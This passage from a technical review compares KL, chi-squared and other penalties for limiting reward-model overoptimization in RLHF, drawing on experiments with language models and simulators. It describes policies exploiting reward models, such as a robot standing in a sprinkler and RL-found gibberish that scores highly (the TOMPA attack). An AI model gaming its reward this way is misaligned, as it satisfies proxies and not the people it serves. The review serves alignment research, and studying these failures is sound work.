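| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The best results are 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference that Huang and colleagues say is not significant. Both come from one pass over the data with β = 0.05, which they call a standard setup for DPO. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for χPO in peak performance.

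χPO does much better away from the standard setup. Cutting β tenfold costs it about 6 points after one pass and costs DPO about 41. The formulas for the optimal policies explain why. Take an answer whose learned reward is 1 above the prompt's normalizing constant. Under DPO its density ratio is e^(1/β), which is about 500 million at β = 0.05 and about 10⁸⁷ at β = 0.005. Under χPO the ratio w solves w + log w = 1/β, which gives about 17 and about 195.

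Comparing χPO and DPO at equal β is not neutral. By the same formulas, χPO's extra chi-squared term makes its penalty at least as large as DPO's for any policy. Huang and colleagues measured the KL distance of both models from the base and found χPO much closer at the same β. Raising DPO's β above 0.05 would also have kept it closer to the base, but the table has no such run.

In their plot of win rate during training, DPO peaked after about half a pass through the data and then declined, while χPO kept improving and then levelled off. The table reports only final models, so it doesn't compare χPO with DPO at its peak. A designer with a reliable judge could stop DPO training at that peak.

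χPO is not immune to long training either. At β = 0.05 its win rate fell from 56.1% after two passes to 48.0% after four, which may reflect overoptimization or ordinary overfitting to the training comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the method as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the win rates in the table cover only one.

### Tuning each penalty separately

Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute. In their language-model experiment, the base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained with each penalty at nine strengths, using five random seeds per strength. The table gives the median true reward. The base policy scores 16.37, and training with no penalty gives 9.16.

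| β | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |

Chi-squared has a higher peak than KL, 16.94 against 16.81, but the difference of 0.13 is small. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.07 for the best chi-squared setting and 0.27 for the best KL setting, which is about twice that difference. Training itself also shifts the scores by a similar amount. At β = 0.8, where the penalty should hold the policy almost exactly at the base, the two medians are 0.24 and 0.12 below the base score.

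True reward also collapses just below the best strength tested for each penalty. Under KL, it is highest at 0.025 and falls to 12.73 at the next strength down. Under chi-squared, it is highest at 0.0008 and collapses at 0.00025. The strengths are about a factor of three apart, so either peak could lie between the tested values. A grid this coarse could miss a peak as narrow as KL's in the three-answer example.

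Laidlaw and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the tuned models' answers with the base model's. The median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. The best seeds were nearly equal, at 54.0% for chi-squared and 53.8% for KL, but the worst were far apart, at 52.0% for chi-squared and 11.9% for KL. At the penalty strength where KL did best, one run in five failed badly.

A designer who trains once and cannot measure true reward would therefore have good reason to prefer chi-squared to KL here, but the two penalties perform nearly equally if the designer can train five times and keep the best model.

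The 8-billion-parameter model that stands in for true reward has its own errors. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could exploit it too, so they did not train a policy directly on it. A gap of 0.13 on this scale might disappear if a different model were the judge.

### Was the KL penalty really KL?

A detail of the language-model experiment may have put KL at a disadvantage. Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for each sampled answer directly to the training loss. With w as the answer's density ratio, the terms are

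- KL: β·(log w + 1/w − 1)
- Chi-squared: β·(w + 1/w − 2)

Averaged over the trained policy's answers, these equal the KL and chi-squared divergences (without the ½). But training follows the gradient of the loss, and a term added this way contributes only the gradient through w, with the sampled answers held fixed. It omits the effect of the policy changing which answers it samples.

For KL, the derivative with respect to log π is 1 − 1/w for each sampled answer. The 1 has no effect on average, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's samples. The remaining −1/w gives exactly the gradient of forward KL. For chi-squared, the derivative is w − 1/w, which gives the gradient of the chi-squared divergence (with the factor of ½) plus the gradient of forward KL.

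If the code differentiates these terms as written, the experiment compared forward KL with a mixture of chi-squared and forward KL. Forward KL penalizes rare exploits less than ordinary KL does, so ordinary KL might have prevented overoptimization at weaker penalties than the KL column suggests.

Forward KL has had some success in practice. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* cites work on diffusion models, a type of generative model, in which a forward KL penalty reduced problems with outputs unlike the training data.

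### Actions and outcomes

The other four environments in Laidlaw and colleagues are simulators in which an agent acts over many steps. One is the traffic simulator. In the second, a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the third, the policy doses insulin for a simulated diabetic and the proxy puts weight on the price of insulin. In the last, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it perceives every tomato as watered.

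The experiments in these environments varied both the divergence and whether it compared the policies' actions or their occupancy measures. Some occupancy penalties counted only situations, and others counted situation-action pairs. The table gives each penalty's median true reward at its best strength, and the occupancy columns use whichever kind of occupancy did better.

| Environment | Base policy | Chi-squared, actions | KL, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy | KL, occupancy |
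|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.24 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 7.62 |

The action columns isolate the effect of the divergence, which made no clear difference to the peak. KL is slightly ahead in three of the four environments and chi-squared in one, but the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds or smaller. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, neither penalty clearly improved on the base policy at any strength.

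Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy helped much more than changing the divergence. In the glucose simulator, it raised true reward by about 27,000 under chi-squared and about 24,000 under KL, and the final rewards under the two divergences differed by only 1,300. Small changes in each insulin dose add up to very different glucose levels in that simulator. In the pandemic simulator, occupancy penalties also helped under both divergences, and KL gave the best result overall.

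The tomato grid is the clearest case for a higher peak. Chi-squared reached 9.17 there, while KL reached at most 7.62, even though KL was tested at fourteen strengths and chi-squared at seven. The gap is many times the variation between seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues give 7.07 for KL in their summary table, but their full results include 7.62 at a weaker penalty.

The grid resembles the three-answer example in that it has an exploit, the sprinkler, at the end of a narrow hallway, and a policy can also make ordinary improvements without it. True reward under KL jumps from 1.17 at one strength to 7.62 at double that strength, so the best KL setting may lie between the two. But to close the gap to chi-squared, a finer search would have to find a setting whose true reward is quite different from that of its neighbors.

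The base policy in this environment is unusually informative because Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random. Penalizing departures from it therefore keeps the agent near a policy that is already almost right. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy even scored higher than a policy trained directly on the true reward, which reached 8.54. The experiment shows that chi-squared can raise the peak, but under conditions that favor any method that keeps the agent close to the base policy.

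Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the density ratio, and chi-squared requires the exponential of that network's output. They capped the resulting penalty and, when estimating the overall divergence, dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training runs. The cap limits the penalty for the rarest states, where chi-squared differs most from KL, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

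### How wide is the workable range?

Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared beats the base policy over a wider range of penalty strengths than KL does, and the language-model experiment shows this clearly. Chi-squared beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08.

The two ranges end at the same strong penalty, as the expansion near the base policy predicts. In that region, chi-squared without the ½ acts like KL at twice the strength, so chi-squared at 0.08 should match KL at 0.16. Its true reward of 16.43 lies between KL's 16.52 at 0.08 and 16.33 at 0.25. Chi-squared's whole advantage is at the weak end, where its range extends to a penalty about thirty times weaker than KL's.

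With chi-squared, setting β below its best value reduces true reward much more here than in the three-answer example. Dividing the best β by about three drops true reward from 16.94 to 14.05, well below the base policy. Setting β too high loses little, but setting it slightly below the best value can lose everything the training gained.

In the simulators, neither the KL nor the chi-squared action penalty consistently works over a wider range of β. In the traffic simulator, dividing the best β by 2.5 lowers true reward from about −1,300 to −50,800 under chi-squared and to −45,700 under KL. In the tomato grid, KL still beats the base policy at half its best β, while chi-squared is well below the base policy at 0.4 times its best. Chi-squared does better in the glucose simulator, where its true reward at one-fiftieth of the best β is about −94,000, against −155,000 for KL, though neither penalty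 beats the base policy there even at its best β.

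## Does the reward model matter more than the penalty?

Skeptics would rather improve the reward than the penalty. Near the base policy, a short calculation supports them.

### How much of the early gain is real

When the penalty is strong, every smooth f-divergence gives the same policy up to scale, and true reward rises by about Cov(U, V)/(β·f″(1)). Putting U in place of V in that calculation gives the rise in proxy reward, Var(U)/(β·f″(1)). Dividing the true gain by the proxy gain cancels both β and f″(1):

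share of the proxy gain that is real = Cov(U, V)/Var(U)

The share depends only on the reward and the base policy. If the error X is independent of V, then Cov(U, V) is Var(V) and Var(U) is Var(V) + Var(X), so the share is

Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

If the reward model's error has 99 times the variance of the true reward, true reward makes up 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, of the gain in proxy reward. When proxy reward rises by 100 points, true reward rises by one, whether the penalty is KL, chi-squared or a Rényi divergence of order 10.

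The loss is smaller if we compare policies at the same distance from the base. The correlation r between U and V is the square root of the share, here 0.1, and the true gain at a given small divergence is proportional to r. A perfect reward would therefore give ten times the true gain, rather than a hundred. Cutting the error variance by a third, from 99 to 66, raises r to about 0.122 and the true gain by 22%, while switching the divergence does not increase the true gain.

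If V and X are independent and normally distributed, the 1% share holds at every distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a proof that an output's expected true reward is then a linear function of its score, with the share as the slope. Raising true reward by one standard deviation means raising the proxy by ten of its standard deviations, which takes a KL divergence of 10²/2 = 50. With a perfect reward it takes ½. True reward never starts to fall in this model, so a penalty has no overoptimization to prevent, and only a better reward helps. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold reward did fall, so noise of this kind cannot be the only error in their reward models.

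### Rare exploits and common ones

Further from the base policy, the share of each proxy reward gain that is also true reward depends on the penalty. At any point in training, the next unit of proxy reward adds Cov(U, V)/Var(U) units of true reward, with the covariance and variance computed over base outputs reweighted by 1/f″(w). In the three-answer example, the share falls from 0.0899/0.0901, or 99.8%, at the base policy to zero by the KL peak.

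We can compare the two remedies in that example by supposing that a better reward model lowers the exploit's score and changes nothing else.

| Exploit's proxy reward | Peak true reward under KL | Peak true reward under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.9989 |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.9995 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under KL, a reward model that halves the exploit's score doubles the peak, but switching to chi-squared raises it far more. A better reward model matches that gain only if it scores the exploit close to or below the good answer, which scores 1.

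The ranking reverses, and the reward model matters more than the penalty, if the base policy produces the exploit once in a hundred answers. In that case, no f-divergence helps, but the policy can reach a true reward of 1 if the reward model scores the exploit at 0.

Common exploits are also easy to find. A sample of 1,000 base answers will contain a one-in-a-hundred exploit about ten times, so the people labeling the sample will probably notice it. A one-in-a-million exploit will almost certainly be missing from the sample. Labeling base answers therefore mostly corrects common errors, which a penalty cannot handle, and misses the rare errors that a steep penalty mainly guards against.

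*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will favor, in addition to predicting existing labels well.

### Larger reward models and more data

For their 2022 measurements, Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of them with no KL penalty. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the base policy. Gold reward closely followed

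d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The value of a was nearly the same for every reward-model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its height is b·d. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from about 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL of about 7 to about 20. A better reward model therefore raised the whole curve, and the effect grew with distance. In the same setup, a stronger KL penalty only acted like early stopping.

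The amount of data also mattered, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above it, more data helped all of them, and larger models generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left gold reward unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would resist optimization equally well, however the models reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. More recent results, described below, suggest that ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model resists optimization.

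### Ensembles

Another way to improve a reward is to average several reward models, so that an exploit has to fool most of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze when this works. If J models each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ²·(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)·ρ)

As J grows, this falls to ρσ² and no further, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

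Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models and found that a panel of four reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to an error correlation ρ of about 0.56. In the earlier example, where the error variance is 99 times the true variance, four such models raise the real share of the gain from 1% to 1.5%. Infinitely many would raise it to 1.8%, while four independent models would raise it to 3.9%. The test may understate the benefit of a panel, because it measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

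They also had panels of judges choose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The full panel was right on about 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Ensembling reduced the inflation of the winning score much more clearly than it improved the answers.

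Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of a panel's scores, including how much the judges disagree, can identify an error that all the judges share, so finding it takes an outside signal of quality. Moya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about penalties on pass/fail rewards.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Developers can label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict that covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gives b·d·log k more gold reward than a single stage would. The first retraining adds 0.69·b·d, the second 0.41·b·d and the third 0.29·b·d. The prediction assumes that the curve's coefficients a and b stay the same across stages and that the stage distances add up to d.

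In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and then a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but for most methods the improvement faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four rounds in every design.

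Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the base model every round was also reliable, though it limits how far training can take the policy. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

Retraining the reward model can also backfire. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and so fills the next training set with data that reinforces them. In their small experiments, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, a problem that more labels would not fix.

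One proposed correction discourages the policy from producing outputs on which the reward model is overconfident. With a one-billion-parameter Llama policy, it won 63% of decided comparisons against ordinary iterated training, but that version calculated overconfidence from the true preferences. A practical version, which estimates overconfidence from how the reward model's scores change between updates, won 54.6% of decided comparisons, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties.

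A corrected reward may also fail when a policy is optimized further than it was during the correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on their repaired rewards, and the policies performed almost optimally in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

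Some recent methods keep a KL penalty and change the reward during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second language model looks for emerging exploits in the policy's answers and describes each one. A judge checks later answers against these descriptions, and training penalizes those that match.

### Regularization with weak and strong reward models

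In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model changes the score a lot, and that the penalty steers training toward flatter regions. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and the penalty gives no protection against an exploit in a flat region.

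One of their experiments varies both the reward and the regularization. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The reward was either a rule-based check of the final answer or a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. Both rewards also gave points for formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems each trained model solved.

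| Regularization | 0.5B model, language-model judge | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, language-model judge | 1.5B model, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL | 24.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The better reward helps somewhat more than the better regularizer, and the regularizer helps more when the reward is weak. With the KL penalty, replacing the judge with the rule adds 20 points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger. With the judge as the reward, replacing KL with the gradient penalty adds 17 and 12 points. With the rule as the reward, the same switch adds 12 and 3. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β or the gradient penalty's strength for these runs, so a tuned KL penalty might close part of the gap between the two regularizers.

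The same pattern appeared with learned reward models. Running the whole pipeline three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave three reward models of different accuracy. The gradient penalty's advantage over KL was largest with the less accurate ones. With the most accurate, a KL penalty whose reference point was periodically reset to the current policy did best, by a small margin. But three reward models are few, and each came with its own starting policy.

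The reset method also shows a limit of reasoning from optimal policies. If each of i stages runs to its optimum, the density ratio is multiplied by e^(U/β) at each stage, so the final policy is the one that a single KL penalty of strength β/i would give. In a summarization task, however, no fixed β matched the resets, and neither did a schedule that lowered β at the same stages. The outcome therefore also depends on the path that training takes, which the formulas for optimal policies leave out.

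*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) treats better reward models and better regularization as complementary. Its reward model, InfoRM, is trained to compress each answer into a short internal representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. In this representation, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers, far from the base policy's answers. The paper's regularizer, IBL, subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance.

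They trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, averaged here over the four models.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model, neither with a penalty | +47 | +60 |
| InfoRM with no penalty against a standard reward model with KL | +54 | 0 |
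| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with no penalty | +6 | +21 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL | +40 | +6 |

On harmlessness prompts, where exploits were more common, adding a KL penalty to the standard reward model closed the whole gap with the better reward model. On helpfulness prompts, the penalty didn't help, and the better reward model performed much better. Neither result supports a general rule that the reward model matters more than the penalty.

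IBL does not fit that rule neatly, because its penalty depends only on the answer and not on how likely the policy is to give it. The penalty is a correction to the reward, so it can reorder answers in ways no f-divergence can. The gains from IBL therefore support the skeptics at least as much as those who want better penalties.

InfoRM and the standard reward model produced very different policies, but InfoRM's advantage barely shows up in accuracy. On held-out comparisons like those in the training data, the two models were within half a percentage point of each other in seven of eight cases, so a designer would have had little reason to choose InfoRM from held-out accuracy alone. On RewardBench, which has different kinds of comparisons, InfoRM led by 1 to 4 points.

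These experiments all use KL as the standard penalty, and none includes chi-squared or a Rényi divergence. They show that regularization matters when the reward model is weak, but not that a different f-divergence would provide that benefit.

### What each improvement costs

Comparing the remedies means little without accounting for the computation and labels they need. An ensemble of J reward models needs J times as much computation as a single model to score each answer. Pooling the data from every round makes the computation needed to train the reward model grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Retraining also needs new labels each time.

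Ackermann and colleagues compare two runs that took nearly the same time and reached about the same accuracy. The run with the gradient penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes, and the run without the penalty and with a 4-billion-parameter judge took 88. The penalty increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

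Switching from KL to chi-squared adds almost no computation for a model that writes single answers, because both penalties use the same density ratio. Measuring true reward well enough to choose β is more expensive. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the median win rates of the two tuned penalties differed by 1.3 points. To detect that difference at two standard errors, a designer would need about 2/0.013², or 12,000, human comparisons for each policy. The designer could instead use those labels to train the reward model, and the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments began to learn at only about 2,000 comparisons.

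## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

A KL penalty only weakly discourages rare outputs, so it fails to prevent overoptimization when the reward has a heavy tail. Measurements so far mostly suggest that reward models have light tails on text a language model would ordinarily write, but they provide much less evidence about text it would almost never write.

### Tests on two reward models

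Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a Llama 7B chat model had written.

One of their tests was the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of a sample's highest scores to a cutoff score. For a Pareto tail with index a, the average settles near 1/a as the cutoff varies. If the average keeps drifting, there is no sign of a power law in the sample.

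On text generated by Llama, Starling's scores looked roughly normal and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Pythia's scores on random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a slight right skew, one outlier and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 among the highest values. If accurate, that estimate implies a tail index of 5, which is heavy enough for a KL penalty to fail, but a chi-squared penalty can handle much heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues give this result less weight because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

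The Hill estimate also depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary for a reward model. A score of 5 against a cutoff of 4 contributes log(5/4), or 0.22. If we add 10 to every score and the cutoff, the same output contributes log(15/14), or 0.07, although the shift doesn't affect training.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran an automated search for strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a policy gives this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Then:

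- The KL divergence is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7), or about 13.35 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms).
- The gain in reward is 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.026, but its own figures give 0.019.)

At the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs, and Kwa and colleagues say this would gain far more reward.

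### The price of an exploit

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, an output with base probability q that scores R points above the others gets most of the probability once R/β exceeds log(1/q). The penalty therefore prevents an exploit from getting most of the probability as long as log(1/q)/R, in nats per point of reward, is above 1/β.

The Starling string requires about 700 nats of KL divergence per point of reward, so it cannot take over the policy until β falls to about 0.0014. The exploit in the three-answer example requires only 1.4 nats per point, which is why the KL penalty fails there at ordinary values of β. In a heavy tail, the nats required per point fall toward zero as the scores become more extreme, so no β is safe. A bounded reward behaves like a heavy-tailed one if the nats required per point drop below 1/β somewhere that training can reach.

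The improbability of a single string can overstate the KL divergence needed to exploit a reward model, because many strings may share the same trick and their probabilities add up. The Starling string has a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token, close to the 10.4 nats of a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, so it is about as improbable as noise. An exploit written in fluent text would be much more probable. Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and they do not rule out that a stronger search would find heavier tails.

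### High-scoring gibberish

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. The reward model scored text that a small Llama model generated on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. In all nine additional cases, the top 20% of the scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was irregular.

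The same reward model has a serious weakness that does not show up in these samples. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced TOMPA, an attack that Zhang and colleagues later used to compare KL with Rényi penalties. It uses reinforcement learning to find gibberish that scores highly. GPT-5's reference answers scored 17.5 on average, while the gibberish scored 33.6 in one version of the attack and 43.8 in the other. Strings of random tokens averaged −3.4, and none beat the reference answer to its prompt. A second reward model, built on Qwen, showed the same pattern.

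The reward model therefore gives high rewards to particular kinds of nonsense, not nonsense in general, and random sampling is very unlikely to produce those kinds. A model can thus have a normal-looking tail on sampled answers and still have many exploits.

This doesn't show that KL-penalized training would find the gibberish, because Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned the penalty off. If the gibberish added 10 nats of KL divergence per token, as the Starling string did, a text of 2,048 tokens would add about 20,000 nats. That is nearly 800 nats for each of the 26 points by which it outscored the GPT-5 answers. The real divergence is probably lower, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models predict repetition well. But even at a tenth of that divergence, a KL penalty with β = 1 would far exceed the gain in reward.

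KL with β = 1 did fail in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but there the policy and the reward model used different vocabularies. The penalty applied to the policy's own vocabulary, so the policy could reach high-scoring gibberish by writing sentences that were fairly ordinary in that vocabulary. With a shared vocabulary, the policy would have to write the gibberish itself, which would incur a much larger penalty.

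Their finding that the reward's upper tail was heavier under KL is also about the trained policy, whereas the theorems are about the base policy. KL's exponential reweighting can make the upper tail heavier even when the reward is light-tailed under the base policy.

### What a sample cannot show

If a kind of output never appears in n independent samples, we can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 3/n. For the 16,000 Llama texts, that limit is about 1 in 5,000, so they can't rule out exploits that occur once in a million outputs.

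The number of samples needed to measure the tail of the errors grows exponentially with the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. At a KL of d nats, a policy can consist entirely of outputs that the base policy produces with a total probability of e^(−d). A sample of 16,000 outputs therefore shows the tail only to about log(16,000), or 9.7 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 500 million.

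Extrapolating a fitted curve doesn't solve this because, as Gui and colleagues point out, a rare heavy-tailed component can leave the observed data looking the same and still determine what happens under stronger selection. Their simulations also show that a heavy tail can take effect slowly. When errors followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is technically heavy-tailed, true reward was still rising at best-of-512. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it had already started to fall.

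### The score's tail and the error's tail

Most of these tests measured the tail of the proxy reward U, because measuring the error X = U − V requires knowing the true reward V. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed U as strong evidence of a light-tailed X, and say that exceptions are possible but unusual. This inference is sound if X and V are independent, because a heavy upper tail in X would then give U one too.

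Without independence, either U or X can have a heavy tail while the other does not. A trading agent's profits may be heavy-tailed because its real successes are, which gives U a heavy tail with little error. The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a reward model scores every answer between 0 and 10, but a few answers do enormous harm. Then U is bounded, but X has a heavy tail because V has a heavy lower tail, and no test on scores alone can detect this.

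Bad answers can receive most of the highest scores even when all the score distributions are light-tailed. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had six reward models score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the incorrect answers' scores have the larger variance, the highest-scoring answer is almost certainly wrong when enough answers are sampled.

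In this model, suppose half of the base policy's answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.25. Optimizing with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β − 0.28/β²).

| | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 71% | 74% |
| β at which it occurs | 0.56 | 0.07 |
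| β at which accuracy falls back to 50% | 0.28 | 0.00002 |

The KL and chi-squared penalties both eventually drive accuracy toward zero, but chi-squared peaks 3 points higher and is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β. A right answer is never more than about three times as likely as a wrong one to receive any given score, so no reweighting of answers by score could exceed 75% accuracy. Any further improvement has to come from the reward model.

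Gui and colleagues found evidence that such errors occur in practice. They compared 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the answers overall. With one of these models, a Starling 7B reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking one at random.

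The spread of the high scores was a worse-than-chance predictor of where limiting the number of candidates would improve accuracy, with an AUC of 0.355 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A measure that used correctness labels reached 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, so a designer learns much more from labels than from the shape of the score distribution.

These errors are also common, since they appear among 32 samples. Where accuracy falls steadily as the score rises, every f-divergence penalty makes the policy worse than the base, because the density ratio never falls as the score rises.

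### When the error is independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues' positive results assume that X and V are independent. Under a KL penalty, their Theorem 4 states that if both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, average true reward grows without bound as β shrinks. KL multiplies an output's probability by e^(U/β), which is e^(X/β) times e^(V/β). With independence, the first factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy's true reward is the same as if the reward had no error, and it rises steadily as β falls.

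The theorem needs slightly lighter tails than it states, since the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at small β when the tail is exponential.

Theorems 5 and 6 describe selecting only outputs with U above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the base level if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential. Gui and colleagues find that when true reward is bounded and errors have exponential tails, true reward levels off between the base average and the maximum.

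Light-tailed error that is independent of true reward supports the skeptics, because the KL penalty is already safe in that case. Independent heavy-tailed error with finite variance supports the proponents. The covariance of proxy reward U and true reward V then equals the variance of V, so a chi-squared penalty can raise true reward where the KL-penalized objective has no maximum. This gain still disappears when β is so small that the policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

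Real errors are probably not independent of quality, and assumptions weaker than independence can seem sufficient but fail. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But an output with a very high score almost always has ordinary quality and a large error, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large V.

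The average V of the selected outputs goes to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as they state. Among outputs with V between −1 and 1, those near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. The conclusion still holds, because the average stays limited even though V itself has no upper limit.

Gui and colleagues show that strong selection can do worse than the base policy. If errors are normal and their variance is largest at one level of true reward, the selected answers converge to that level as selection gets stronger. So if the reward model is least reliable on bad answers, selection eventually favors bad answers.

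### Errors that an adversary chooses

Some results assume the worst-case errors instead of describing the errors. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximizing a penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing reward against an opponent who may lower it within limits set by the penalty. For KL, the opponent may subtract any error X for which E₀[e^(X/β)] is at most 1.

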